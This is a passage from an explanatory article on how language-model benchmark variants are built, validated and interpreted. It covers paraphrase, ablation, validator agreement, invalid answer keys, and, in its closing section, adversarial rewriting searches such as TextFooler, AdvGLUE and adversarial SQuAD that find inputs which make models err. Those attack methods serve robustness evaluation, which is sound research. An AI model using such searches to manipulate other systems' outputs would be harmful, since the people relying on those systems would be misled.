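The percentages also don't show how common the problem is in mathematics generally. The researchers built what they call a "stress set" from problems that the base version of Qwen3-8B had failed eight times, though it had solved each tested step at least once. Chance also affects the results. The further-trained model solved 165 problems with at least one level of help but only 140 with the most help, so it failed at least 25 with the most help that it had solved with less. The models behind these results all came out in 2024 or 2025, and none is a leading commercial model.

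### Withholding the numbers

Yan and colleagues, whose *Cascaded Information Disclosure* hid the options of multiple-choice questions, also separated the method from the arithmetic in 100 GSM8K problems. They replaced the names and numbers with variables and asked the model for a general formula. A second model turned the formula into code, which they ran with the original numbers. When Phi-4 wrote the code, scores rose from 21% in the usual format to 74% for Gemma 2 9B and from 52% to 91% for Phi-4, but fell from 76% to 70% for Qwen2.5-7B.

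Gemma 2 9B's 21% almost certainly reflects a fault in the test rather than weak arithmetic, because the model solved 86 or 87% of the same 100 questions in the two studies of GSM-Symbolic. Phi-4's 52% looks doubtful for the same reason. Yan and colleagues report that the software they used for the standard GSM8K test doesn't put prompts into the conversational format that these models expect, and that Phi-4 tends to return nothing when the format is wrong. The new procedure probably produced most of the apparent gain by avoiding this fault.

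Their check of the multiple-choice procedure is more convincing. They replaced the tested model's free-form answer with an explanation written by a human expert, then asked six different models to match it to an option. The models chose correctly 95.5 to 99.3% of the time, so a good explanation seldom leads to a wrong choice. The check doesn't show how often the matching model chooses the correct option when the explanation is poor.

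### Asking about the solution

In *Benchmark Self-Evolving*, Wang and colleagues asked models three kinds of questions about a problem's solution. Planning questions cover the steps the solution needs, retrieval questions cover the parts of the text it depends on, and knowledge questions cover the unstated facts or rules it requires. GPT-4 wrote each question with one right and one wrong answer, and the tested model chose between them.

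ChatGLM scored below ChatGPT on the original benchmarks but beat it on all three kinds of question because ChatGPT strongly preferred option A. Llama 2 and Mistral also preferred A, while GPT-4 and ChatGLM were close to neutral, so the raw scores disadvantaged some models.

The researchers estimated each model's preference for one letter from how often it chose A when A was right and when B was right. They treated its choices as the product of that preference and its real judgement of the options, then divided out the preference. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time when A is right but only 60% when B is right. Its raw score is 75% if the two are equally common. Under this method, the model's preference for A multiplies its odds of choosing A by about 2.4. Removing that preference gives an accuracy of 79% whichever letter is right.

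This corrected score estimates how the model would perform without its preference, assuming the preference is equally strong on every question. Asking each question twice, with the options swapped, would be a more direct check.

After the correction, GPT-4 was best on all three kinds of question and Mistral was worst. Every model scored lowest on planning, but that may be partly because the three kinds of question came from different mixtures of benchmarks. GSM8K supplied planning questions but no retrieval or knowledge questions. It would be fairer to compare the three abilities on only the two benchmarks that have all three kinds of question, which cover family relationships and medicine.

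A model can also choose a description of a plan without planning. GPT-4 made each wrong option by altering the right one, and the alteration may be easy to spot. Memorised answers, however, seem to help little on these questions. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 2 7B on the benchmarks' training items and another on both the training and test items. On the questions about solutions, the first copy did better than the original model, but the second did worse than the original.

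### Does a drop after paraphrase measure language understanding?

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents*, assigned five transformations to three abilities taken from the study of human intelligence:

- Language understanding: paraphrase the question, paraphrase the options, or shuffle the options.
- Problem solving: add context that doesn't help to answer the question.
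- Domain knowledge: add a wrong option that is related to the topic.

GPT-4-Turbo made the changes and checked them. These are some of the results for MMLU when the researchers applied all the transformations for one ability:

| Model | Original score | Loss, "language understanding" | Loss, "problem solving" | Loss, "domain knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.40 | 9.22 | 2.92 | 2.98 |
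| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.12 | 7.10 | 0.73 | 3.51 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 66.49 | 5.31 | 0.48 | 4.85 |
| Llama 2 70B | 56.85 | 2.31 | −0.75 | 2.62 |

These losses probably don't measure a lack of language understanding, since that would mean GPT-4-Turbo has the poorest understanding of the four models and Llama 2 the best. Stronger models have more right answers to lose, but that alone doesn't explain the ranking, because Llama 2 also lost the smallest share of its right answers.

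GPT-4-Turbo does score highest after transformation, and Zhu and colleagues use these scores to compare the three abilities. They report correlations of 0.986 to 0.994 between them and suggest that the abilities are closely related. But all three tests use the same underlying questions, so a model that knows more of the answers will do better on each test, whether or not the transformations test related abilities. The correlations are also higher because they combine MMLU with the much easier ARC questions.

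Correlating the losses removes most of this overlap. The correlations, calculated from the published scores of six models on both benchmarks, are 0.79 between the losses for language understanding and problem solving, −0.08 between language understanding and domain knowledge, and −0.03 between problem solving and domain knowledge. Twelve pairs of values are too few for a firm conclusion, and the losses share some random error because each is measured from the same original score. Even so, the near-perfect correlations evidently come from the models' general level of performance.

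The published examples also show that a paraphrase can change the ability an item tests. One MMLU item quotes a sentence by the historian Edward Gibbon about worship in the Roman world and asks for a summary of his view. The rewritten item omits the quotation and asks how Gibbon describes Roman attitudes to religion, so it tests knowledge of Gibbon instead of reading. An ARC item asks what happens when a meteorite makes a planet rotate faster. The rewritten question gives away the answer by stating that the planet's day has become shorter. Both examples combine all the transformations, but the change in task comes from rewording the question.

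Zhu and colleagues also looked at 50 GSM8K items that GPT-4-Turbo got right before the changes and wrong after them. Some failures were misreadings, which fit the label. In others, the model understood the question but miscalculated, or found the right number but gave it in the wrong format. Some rewrites had changed the question's meaning.

Their other explanation for the losses is that models had memorised the original items. This conflicts with using the same losses to measure understanding, since a model may understand a paraphrase but not have memorised it. To test the memorisation explanation, they collected 30 new reasoning questions. GPT-4 scored 60% on both the original and rewritten versions. If poor language understanding caused the losses, they should appear on new questions too. But a drop of 6.7 points, as large as GPT-4-Turbo's on GSM8K, would be only two questions out of 30,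 so the test was too small to decide between the explanations.

A lower score after paraphrasing therefore doesn't show that the model failed to understand the language. As with scrambled text, asking the model to restate the question before answering would help separate misreading from other errors.

### Does the model use these steps?

Researchers usually test the steps that a person would write down, such as finding that Janet sells 9 eggs and then multiplying by $2 to get her income. But a model could also value all the eggs at $32 and subtract $14 for those she uses, without ever working out that she sells nine. Failing the sub-question about how many eggs she sells would therefore be no evidence that the model had guessed her income, and passing it would not show that the model works out that number when it solves the full problem.

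The number of steps is also partly a choice. Wang, Ma and colleagues point out that a finer roadmap makes their test of the steps stricter, because a model has to pass every step. Splitting a problem into eight steps instead of two could therefore change the diagnosis from "can't combine the steps" to "can't do a step", even if the model stayed the same. Their results on whether help let a model solve a problem it had failed were more stable, and agreed for 83 to 87% of problems when a different model wrote the roadmaps.

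Giving a model a false result for a step can show whether it uses that step. If the prompt states that Janet sells eight eggs, a model that answers $16 has used the number, while one that still answers $18 has probably worked the problem out itself. The further-trained Qwen model solved almost as many problems with wrong answers to the steps as with the roadmap alone (119 against 123), so it can't have depended on those answers much. But the model may have ignored the wrong answers because they came from other problems and were obviously out of place, so a slightly wrong number would be a better test.

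A model may also fail a step only because of how the question is asked. Thakur and colleagues found that turning a problem into a series of smaller questions reduced the number of correct answers more than any of their other changes, although the full problem contained the same task. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking each sub-question in several wordings and in the same format as the original. If a model fails every version of a sub-question but reliably solves the full problem, it becomes much more likely that the model is using a shortcut or a different method.

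In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of the model and left the benchmark questions unchanged. For each of ten abilities, such as deduction or quantitative reasoning, they had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They identified the parameters that mattered most for those questions, set these to zero (about 1% of the parameters in the relevant layers), and ran the modified model on standard benchmarks. They then divided the loss in accuracy by how far the original model's accuracy had been above chance.

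This is a more direct test of what the model uses, but it works only if the disabled parameters serve mainly one ability. Disabling those for quantitative reasoning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, from 77.3% to 74.2%. Disabling those for recalling details from a passage lowered it slightly more, to 73.5%. A model that had lost its quantitative reasoning would be very unlikely to score 74.2% on arithmetic problems, so other parameters probably do much of the same work. Kim and colleagues tested only three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Outsiders can't use the method on a commercial model whose parameters are private.

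In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) estimated language models' mathematical abilities without changing the questions or the models. A language model labelled each question with the abilities it needs, from a list of 35, and experts checked samples of the labels. A statistical model then estimated the abilities of 41 language models from their right and wrong answers. It predicted their answers to unseen questions fairly well, scoring 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Much of that could come from differences in the models' general strength and the questions' difficulty. The labels also describe how one would expect a person to solve each question, so good predictions don't establish that the language models solve it that way.

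## Whether transformed items keep their answers

A variant is invalid if its answer key is wrong or if it has no single correct answer. The scoring program will usually mark a sensible reply to an invalid variant as a mistake, and that failure should not count against the model. Examples from published experiments include the cod problem with missing weights and the question about Gibbon without its quotation. A few invalid variants can account for most of a strong model's failures, though they hardly affect a weak model's results.

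### Same meaning, same answer, same difficulty

Researchers often call a variant "equivalent" to its original without saying in what respect. The item about Janet's ducks, whose answer is $18, shows how meaning, answer and difficulty can come apart:

| Change | Same meaning? | Same answer? | Same difficulty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sells "the rest" instead of "the remainder" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
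| She eats four eggs and bakes with three, instead of the reverse | No | Yes | Yes |
| Her ducks lay "four squared" eggs a day | Yes | Yes | No, slightly harder |
| She also breaks two eggs on the way to the market | No | No, now $14 | No, one more step |

The original answer key stays correct as long as the transformation doesn't change the answer. But to show that a model is sensitive to wording, researchers also need the transformation to preserve the item's meaning, and to show that a model lacks an ability, they need variants that are no harder than the originals.

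Most checks test only whether the answer stays the same. In BenchDrift, Thakur and colleagues have a validator judge whether a reader who sees only the variant would reach the original answer. "Half an hour" can therefore replace "30 minutes", but "72 hours" can't replace "8 days". This tests the answer key well but doesn't measure difficulty, so a variant can pass even if it gives the solver the formula or buries the facts in a long story.

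### What each kind of check misses

| Method | How it protects the key | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The program makes only changes that should never affect the answer | Items that break the rule's assumption |
| Recomputation from a template | The program calculates a new key from the new numbers | Text that doesn't match the formula |
| Execution or formal proof | A computer runs the solution or checks every step of a proof | A faulty translation of the question into code or logic |
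| Model validator | A language model reads the variant and judges the key | Misreadings it shares with the model that wrote the variant |
| Human review | A person reads or solves the variant | Slips, and missing facts that the reviewer supplies from memory |

Even a simple fixed rule, such as shuffling the answer options, can make the recorded answer wrong. If one option is "both A and B", moving the others changes what it refers to. Deleting small words can remove information needed to answer the question. "The price fell to $8" and "the price fell by $8" both become "the price fell $8", so the reader can no longer tell what the new price is.

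Recomputation prevents arithmetic errors, but it doesn't check whether the formula matches the story. If someone adds the broken eggs to Janet's problem and leaves the formula alone, the program will still calculate $18. A solver given (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 will likewise evaluate it correctly, even though the expression no longer fits the problem. A proof assistant, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof, can guarantee that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the English question. For programming tasks, running code against tests confirms only the behaviour those tests cover.

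A model validator or a person can notice such a mismatch by reading the text. Both are less reliable at long calculations and may be too ready to approve an answer they are shown. A reviewer who has just read the original may also miss that the variant leaves out a number. A stronger check is to have the reviewer solve the variant without seeing the original or the key.

Recomputation and human reading work well together because they miss different errors. A second model validator helps much less if it tends to misread the same sentences as the first.

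### The Benchmark Self-Evolving pipeline

In *Benchmark Self-Evolving*, the source of several variants of Janet's item, Wang and colleagues relied almost entirely on model validation. They drew 100 items from each of five benchmarks: GSM8K, CLUTRR (family relationships), StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need unstated facts), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and MedQA (medical exams). GPT-4 then did four jobs:

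1. As the *pre-filter*, it answered each original item. The researchers discarded an item if its answer didn't match the key.
2. As the *creator*, it received the item with its answer and rewrote the story or the question. If the change called for a new answer, it worked that out step by step.
3. As the *wrong-option writer*, it altered the new answer to make an incorrect one.
4. As the *verifier*, it judged each of the two answers separately. A variant survived only if GPT-4 accepted the intended answer and rejected the incorrect one.

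For the version of Janet's item with 20 eggs, the creator must produce both the new story and its answer, $27.50. If the wrong option is $25, the verifier must accept $27.50 and reject $25. The second judgement catches a verifier that approves everything, but not one that repeats the creator's mistake. If GPT-4 misreads a story when writing the key, it may well misread it again when checking the key, accept its own wrong answer and reject the other option.

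The pre-filter removed 47 of the 500 originals, or about 9%, including only four from GSM8K but 17 from StrategyQA. Wang and colleagues report that verification then removed about 22% of the variants. That figure is an average of the five benchmarks' rates, and its BoolQ total leaves out 67 surviving questions. According to the published counts, verification rejected 566 of the 2,837 variants, or about 20%.

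The rejection rate depended heavily on the kind of edit. It averaged about 9% for rewording and for added noise, and 39% for changed facts, reaching 50% on MedQA. Changed facts are riskier because GPT-4 has to find a new answer instead of keeping one that a person recorded. But a rejection means only that GPT-4's judgements conflicted. Some of the rejected variants were probably valid but too hard for GPT-4 to verify, so the remaining set over-represents variants that GPT-4 finds easy.

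### What 147 out of 155 implies

The researchers then checked a sample by hand. For each kind of edit on each benchmark, they drew five variants that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. They judged 147 of the 155 variants (94.8%) accurate.

The share of invalid variants in the full set is probably lower than 5.2%, because that figure comes from a sample of only ChatGPT's failures. A correct reply to a variant with a wrong key counts as a failure, so invalid variants should be more common among failures. ChatGPT failed about a quarter of the variants, excluding the separate questions about how to solve each problem. If it failed every invalid variant, about 1.3% of all variants would be invalid (5.2% × 25%).

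This estimate could be too low. ChatGPT may sometimes have given the same wrong answer as the key, in which case the variant counted as a success and could not enter the sample. If that happened with half of the invalid variants, their overall share would be 2.6%. The estimate also rests on only eight errors, so the 95% interval for the share among failures is wide, from roughly 3% to 10%. The people who judged the variants had also built the pipeline.

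The audit shows more directly that about one in 20 of ChatGPT's failures are spurious, so invalid variants explain little of its poor results. They could explain a larger share of the failures of a model that fails much less often.

### GPT-4's fall from 100%

GPT-4 scored 100% on the originals because the researchers had discarded every item it got wrong. Its score on the transformed items could therefore only stay the same or fall.

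For example, suppose a model always solves 900 of 1,000 items and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 100. It will solve about 950 on the first run. If the researcher keeps those 950 and tests the model again on the same text, it will solve about 925 of them, so its score on the kept items falls from 100% to 97.4%. A model that answers with little randomness might repeat its first answers to identical text, but even a trivial edit could change the outcome on the borderline items.

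GPT-4's actual loss on GSM8K was 2.90 points for rewording, noise and changed facts combined. The changes in accuracy from those three kinds of edit were as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | GSM8K | CLUTRR | BoolQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −2.90 | −6.58 | −2.65 | −9.80 |
| ChatGPT | −12.04 | −3.51 | +0.88 | −11.76 |
| ChatGLM | −4.56 | −7.45 | +2.66 | −6.86 |
| Llama 2 70B | +2.07 | +2.63 | 0.00 | −9.31 |
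| Mistral 7B | −4.15 | −3.95 | +3.99 | +3.43 |

(The published table gives ChatGLM's change on MedQA as a gain, but the two scores beside it show a loss.)

GPT-4 was the only model that lost accuracy on all four benchmarks, but it was also the only one whose accuracy could not have risen, so the other models' mixed results are more informative. Wang and colleagues found that rewording and noise had little effect on their own. Changing the facts lowered accuracy more, and asking a more complicated question lowered it the most.

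The losses of 6.58 points on CLUTRR and 9.80 on MedQA may well be too large for selection alone to explain, but the published scores don't show how much of each loss comes from selection. Wang and colleagues adjust GPT-4's scores for the discarded items by assuming that it would fail every variant of them. This lowers the GSM8K baseline from 100% to 96% and reduces the variant score by the same proportion. The adjustment makes the comparison with other models fairer, but it assumes that GPT-4 would make no gains on the discarded items, and a fair estimate of the drop needs to count any such gains.

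Verification by the same model has the opposite effect. It removes variants on which GPT-4's answer differs from the key, so GPT-4 should do unusually well on the rest. This could explain an odd result from a second round, in which GPT-4o took over all four jobs and reworked the first round's GSM8K variants. On the same three kinds of edit, ChatGPT's score fell from 79.25% to 70.69%, but GPT-4's rose from 97.10% to 99.13%. GPT-4o had first discarded the variants it couldn't answer, which probably included many that GPT-4 had failed because they were either hard or invalid.

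Researchers could avoid most of these problems by including items the model originally got wrong, rerunning the original items as a control, and choosing a validator unrelated to the models under test.

### Brittlebench's 99.8%

*Brittlebench* reports a validity check in which GPT-5 judged that 99.8% of 2,400 variants kept all the crucial information. The variants were made with the four riskiest edits: typos, deleted small words, merged words and split words. In the five failures, the edits damaged logical expressions, mathematical notation, scientific constants or words that relate quantities, such as "greater than".

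Three experts also labelled 840 variants, 35 for each combination of edit and benchmark. They agreed with GPT-5's judgement 94% of the time, but the description of this check doesn't give the share of variants they passed. If GPT-5 flagged almost nothing in this subset too, most of the disagreements must be over variants that the experts thought had lost something important.

The agreement between the experts suggests an even higher rate. They gave the same label 89.2% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.714. For yes/no labels, these figures imply that each expert flagged about a quarter of the variants. That is inconsistent with 94% agreement with a judge that flags almost none, so the figures may not all refer to the same labels. The experts' own pass rate would resolve the discrepancy.

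The difference between 0.2% and 6% is large enough to change the interpretation of the main results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% on the originals. If 6% of the variants had lost essential information and Claude could only guess among four options on those, its average score would fall by about 0.06 × (78.6 − 25), or 3.2 points. That would be most of the drop from typos (4.28 points) or from deleted small words (4.56 points). At 0.2%, the effect would be only 0.1 points. But Claude lost only 1.9 points from merging or splitting words, so a 6% rate can't apply to every type of edit unless Claude could still answer many of the damaged questions.

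*Brittlebench* also used a language model to produce numerical representations of each original and its variant, and found an average similarity of 0.962, where 1 means identical. This is weak evidence that the answers stayed the same. Replacing "fell to $8" with "fell by $8" changes the answer, but two long questions that differ only in that word would probably still have very similar representations.

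In a separate check, three experts rated the paraphrases on a five-point scale, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. This is good evidence that the paraphrases read well and stay close to the originals. But the experts rated overall quality, not whether the answer stayed the same, so they might have given a 4 to a fluent paraphrase that omits one condition.

### BenchDrift's exchange of validators

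To test whether BenchDrift's results depended on which language models wrote the variants, validated them and marked the answers, Thakur and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models in those roles:

| Writer | Validator | Marker | Average loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.3 70B | 45.9% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral Large | Mistral Large | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | Mistral Large | Mistral Large | 34.5% |
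| Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B | 34.0% |

The main configuration, in the top row, has a considerably higher loss rate than the others. Thakur and colleagues say that the shift of up to 11.9 points lies within the confidence intervals of the individual results, but the intervals they report are no wider than ±4.4 points. About a quarter of the average loss therefore depended on which models ran the test, though the choice of writer had little effect. Replacing the validator and the marker together produced the biggest change, so either the original validator let through more altered problems or the original marker was stricter.

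The fragility ranking of the tested models barely changed between configurations. Thakur and colleagues take this as support for the measurement, but it doesn't rule out invalid variants. Nearly every model will fail a problem that has lost a necessary number, which lowers all the scores and leaves the ranking much the same. Invalid variants would also make the same transformations the most harmful across models, since a transformation that often produces them would lower every model's score.

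Such errors are more serious for worst-case scores. If 2% of variants are invalid and the errors fall at random, about a third of problems with 20 variants will include at least one invalid variant, by the earlier formula for several variants of one item.

Two of the listed transformations, "content removal" and "added ambiguity", sound unlikely to preserve the answer. They apply only to long problems, and their names may be misleading, since an appendix describes similar edits as removing redundancy and resolving ambiguity. Examples of the finished variants would show what the edits do. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they did no human validation and that all the models they tried could share a blind spot.

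### When every validator agrees

A panel of validators can still miss many errors, although it should be safer than a single validator. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) edits questions and their accompanying passages. Most of the edits are meant to leave the passage unable to support an answer, so that the model should decline to give one. An edit might, for example, add a contradictory figure or remove the name that the question asks for. Milder edits leave the question answerable, to catch models that refuse too readily.

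Four language models wrote the variants, and all four then checked each one against seven criteria. A variant was kept only if all four approved it. An expert reviewed 180 randomly chosen variants from each of the two finished benchmarks and passed 93.1% in one and 88.3% in the other.

So 7 to 12% of the variants failed human review after four models had approved them. Some of these may still have a correct key, because the models' criteria also covered other properties, such as whether an edit had the intended strength. But the sample was random, so these rates are easier to interpret than the one from ChatGPT's failures. They also come from a harder task than rewording, because a validator has to be sure that no answer remains anywhere in the text, which in the second benchmark spans several documents.

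The models applied different standards when validating variants. In one benchmark, they approved an average of 91.0% of their own variants but only 82.1% of one another's. But Claude Sonnet 4 approved only 75.7% of its own variants, while the other models approved 97.3% of them. Kappa between pairs of validators was as low as 0.061, so some pairs agreed on which variants to reject barely more than they would by chance.

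If the validators' oversights were unrelated, requiring a unanimous vote would be a very effective filter. Suppose 20% of candidates are bad, all the good ones pass, and each of four validators independently misses half of the bad ones. Only one in 16 bad candidates would pass, and about 1.5% of the final set would be bad. The expert rejected several times that share, so the validators may have shared some important oversights, or the expert may have applied a stricter standard than any of them.

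Writing new items doesn't remove the problem. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six language models write questions on subjects such as medicine and computer science. Automatic checks rejected between 3.5% (GPT-5 mini) and 14.1% (a Qwen model) of each model's questions. Among the questions that passed, those from models with higher rejection rates tended to be worse at separating strong models from weak ones (a correlation of −0.62). Broken questions that the checks missed could explain this, since a strong model has no advantage on a question without a right answer. But with only six models writing questions, the correlation could easily be due to chance.

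### Errors in the original keys

A variant can also inherit a wrong answer key from the original, in which case a model that solves the problem correctly will be marked wrong on both versions. The error lowers both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the mean drop, but it lowers worst-case accuracy and may look like a stable inability to solve the problem.

The pattern changes if the model has memorised the faulty key. It may give the recorded answer to the original and the true answer to the reworded version, so its only correct reply is marked wrong and counted as a drop in performance. If the researchers recompute the variant's key from a correct formula, a model that has not memorised the faulty key will be marked wrong on the original and right on the variant. The apparent gain from the new wording comes from the corrected key.

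The pre-filter in *Benchmark Self-Evolving* should remove many faulty originals, since GPT-4 will often disagree with a wrong key. It also removes items that are merely difficult, and the results don't show how many of the 47 discarded items belong to each group. Wang and colleagues tested four other models on the discarded items, and the models missed between 60% and 83% of them. Mistral missed 15 of the 17 discarded StrategyQA items, which are yes/no questions, so guessing would have produced only eight or nine misses. The keys could be wrong, or the questions could mislead many models in the same way. Someone would have to check the facts to find out which.

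Ambiguity in the original item is harder to handle than a plain error. One GSM8K problem doesn't say how many weeks to count in a month, so its answer key is defensible, but so are other answers. Rewording the problem to state the number improves it but also changes what the solver has to do. Any resulting gain in accuracy then reflects the fault in the original rather than the model's sensitivity to wording.

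### The share of failures that invalid variants cause

Let v be the share of variants that are invalid and f the model's failure rate on the valid ones. Assume that the scoring program counts every invalid variant as a failure. The failures then come from two places:

- invalid variants, which make up v of the whole set
- valid variants that the model gets wrong, which make up (1 − v)f

The share of all observed failures that invalid variants cause is therefore

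v / (v + (1 − v)f).

Suppose 20 of 1,000 variants are invalid (v = 2%) and all 20 are recorded as failures. A model that fails 5% of the other 980 makes 49 real mistakes, so 20 of its 69 recorded failures, or 29%, are spurious. A better model that fails 1% of the valid variants makes about 10 real mistakes, so 20 of its roughly 30 recorded failures, or 67%, are spurious.

| Invalid share, v | f = 25% | f = 5% | f = 1% |
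|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 4% | 17% |
| 2% | 8% | 29% | 67% |
| 5% | 17% | 51% | 84% |

Models in the same table row are tested on the same variants, but errors in those variants matter far more for a strong model, so one audit can't serve for all models. In *Benchmark Self-Evolving*, GPT-4 failed only seven of the 241 GSM8K variants with rewording, noise or changed facts. If 1.3% of the variants were invalid, about three of those seven failures could be spurious, compared with one in 20 of ChatGPT's failures across the whole set. The true number for GPT-4 may be lower, because it had approved all these answer keys and would often make the same mistake again, matching the wrong key.

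The formula overstates the share whenever models get credit on invalid variants. On a multiple-choice item with no correct option, a guess matches the key about a quarter of the time. If the program counts only a proportion s of the invalid variants as failures, sv replaces v in the numerator and in the first term of the denominator. With v = 2%, f = 5% and s = 75%, the share falls from 29% to 23%.

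Invalid variants also reduce a strong model's average score more than a weak model's. A model that solves 98% of the originals will lose nearly two points if 2% of the variants are impossible, while one that solves 50% will lose about one. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that better models are more fragile.

### A checking procedure

A random audit can show that a set is good enough for weak models, but it is very inefficient for strong ones. Suppose a model fails 1% of valid variants and the researcher wants no more than 10% of its recorded failures to be spurious. The invalid share must then be below about 0.11%. If an audit finds no errors in n randomly chosen variants, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3/n, so the researcher would have to read around 2,700 variants without finding an error. Reading the 30 or so failures that a strong model makes on 1,000 variants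 is much less work and shows directly how many of them are spurious.

The following procedure uses both kinds of reading:

1. Check the originals first. Two people solve each one without the key, and the researchers repair or remove any item on which their answers differ from each other or from the key.
2. Decide what each transformation has to preserve. For rewording, this should include the meaning and, as far as possible, the difficulty as well as the answer.
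3. Calculate the key by program wherever the item allows it, and have someone solve the finished text independently. A disagreement can reveal either a faulty formula or a faulty story.
4. Audit a random sample of each kind of edit and report the error rates separately. An average over hundreds of harmless spacing changes can hide a bad rate for changed facts.
5. Run the models, then collect every variant that any of the strongest ones failed. Add a similar number that they all passed, and mix the two groups.
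6. Give this collection to reviewers who can't see the models' answers, the recorded keys or which group a variant came from. They solve each variant and note any missing or ambiguous information.
7. Remove or repair invalid variants for every model, including those that got credit for them, and publish the scores from before and after.

The review includes variants that models passed so that reviewers can find wrong keys that the models reproduced. Without these variants, reviewers would remove only the errors that had hurt the strong models and leave those that had helped them, which would bias the corrected scores upwards. Reviewers still check the strong models' failures more heavily than the rest of the set, so the random sample gives a better estimate of the overall error rate.

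In the example with 30 failures, the reviewers might find that 20 of the variants were invalid. The model's failure rate would then fall from 3% (30 out of 1,000) to about 1% (10 out of 980), and a researcher studying why the model fails would have 10 genuine failures to explain instead of 30 apparent ones.

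## How adversarial rewriting differs

For most of the variants described so far, researchers chose the edit before they knew how the tested model would answer. In *adversarial rewriting*, they use a particular model's answers to search among many rewrites of an item for one that the model gets wrong. Researchers usually call this an attack, even when the task is harmless, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

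### The search loop

A typical search has five steps:

1. The program starts with an item that the model answers correctly.
2. It proposes a small change, such as one new word, and discards it if a similarity check suggests that the meaning has moved too far.
3. It gives the altered text to the model and records the answer, along with the probability of the correct answer if the model reveals it.
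4. It keeps the change if that probability fell, and otherwise goes back to the earlier text.
5. It stops when the model's answer no longer matches the key, or when it reaches a limit on edits or queries.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempted items for which the search finds an answer that differs from the key.

In *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let the program insert, delete or replace a token at each step. It chose the most damaging edit using the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the error. The program could change up to 30% of the tokens, and it skipped any edit that took the similarity score below 0.5. BERT's accuracy on the IMDB film reviews fell from 90.4% to 3.5%, with an average of 1.3% of the tokens changed.

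In a review of a few hundred words, 1.3% is a handful of edits. Guo and colleagues report that three human judges found the altered texts mostly faithful to the originals. But a small number of edits doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since deleting a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

### TextFooler and adversarial SQuAD

TextFooler (Jin and colleagues, 2019) doesn't need the model's gradients. According to *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), it ranks words by how much the model's prediction score changes when each one is removed. It then replaces the most important words one at a time until the predicted label changes. Each replacement must be close in meaning, belong to the same part of speech and keep the whole sentence similar to the original, as measured by automatic scores.

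A rewrite can do well on those scores even when it changes the meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, as a person might well do.

SQuAD is a reading test in which a system answers a question from a short passage. Adversarial SQuAD, by Jia and Liang (2017), added a sentence to the passage and left the original text unchanged. The added sentence shares words with the question and looks like an answer to it, but is about something else. If the question asks who won a match in 1998, the added sentence might name the winner of a different match in 1997. A system that looks for the sentence sharing the most words with the question will pick the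 wrong name.

One version of this test, AddSent, tried several such sentences on the system and kept the one that lowered its score the most. Another, AddOneSent, picked a sentence at random without testing it on the system, which makes it much closer to the ordinary distractors of the earlier sections. Both versions generate their sentences by the same process, so any difference between a system's scores on the two comes from how the sentence was chosen.

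### What changes when the model guides the edits

| | Fixed transformation | Adversarial rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Measure the effect of a defined change | Find an error |
| Items | Ideally all of them, including those the model first got wrong | Usually only those the model first got right |
| Cost | One query per variant | Often tens or thousands of queries per item |
| Comparing models | Every model answers the same variants | Each model normally gets its own variants |
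| Meaning of the failure rate | Share of the chosen variants that the model gets wrong | Share of items on which this search found a disagreement with the key |

The last two rows cause the most trouble in interpreting results. An attack success rate of 90% reflects the search program as much as the model, because it depends on which edits the program may make, how many it may try and how it chooses among them.

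Morris and colleagues showed this by comparing TextFooler with GeneticAttack, an older program that keeps a set of altered texts and repeatedly combines the most promising ones. TextFooler had the higher published success rate, but it accepted looser synonyms. When both search methods used TextFooler's limits on film reviews, GeneticAttack's method succeeded on 95.0% of attempts and TextFooler's on 91.1%. However, GeneticAttack's method took an average of 3,226 queries per review, compared with 77 for TextFooler's.

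Even 77 queries would take a lot of compute for a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer. Researchers who study such models therefore have a strong incentive to search on a model that needs less compute and reuse what they find.

### Rewrites found on one model and reused on others

Reusing adversarial variants produces an intermediate kind of test. The variants depend on the one or few models used in the search, but every later model answers the same ones, so their scores are comparable. Singh and colleagues used a mild version of this approach in their strictest filter, which removed every rewritten story that three models had solved.

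AdvGLUE is a larger example. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, an older collection of language tests that includes sentiment, duplicate questions and natural language inference. For attacks that need a target model, they used three models based on BERT and RoBERTa, kept only the rewrites that fooled all three, and then asked people to check the labels. The benchmark also contains rule-based and human-written examples that did not go through this filtering.

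| Model | Average on GLUE | Average on AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |

The search did not use ELECTRA or DeBERTa, so the 19-point gap between them is a fair comparison on this set of examples. BERT and RoBERTa were at a disadvantage because the program had searched for weaknesses in models of the same kinds, trained with different random seeds. ELECTRA still scored below RoBERTa, so the examples clearly exploit some weaknesses that several models share.

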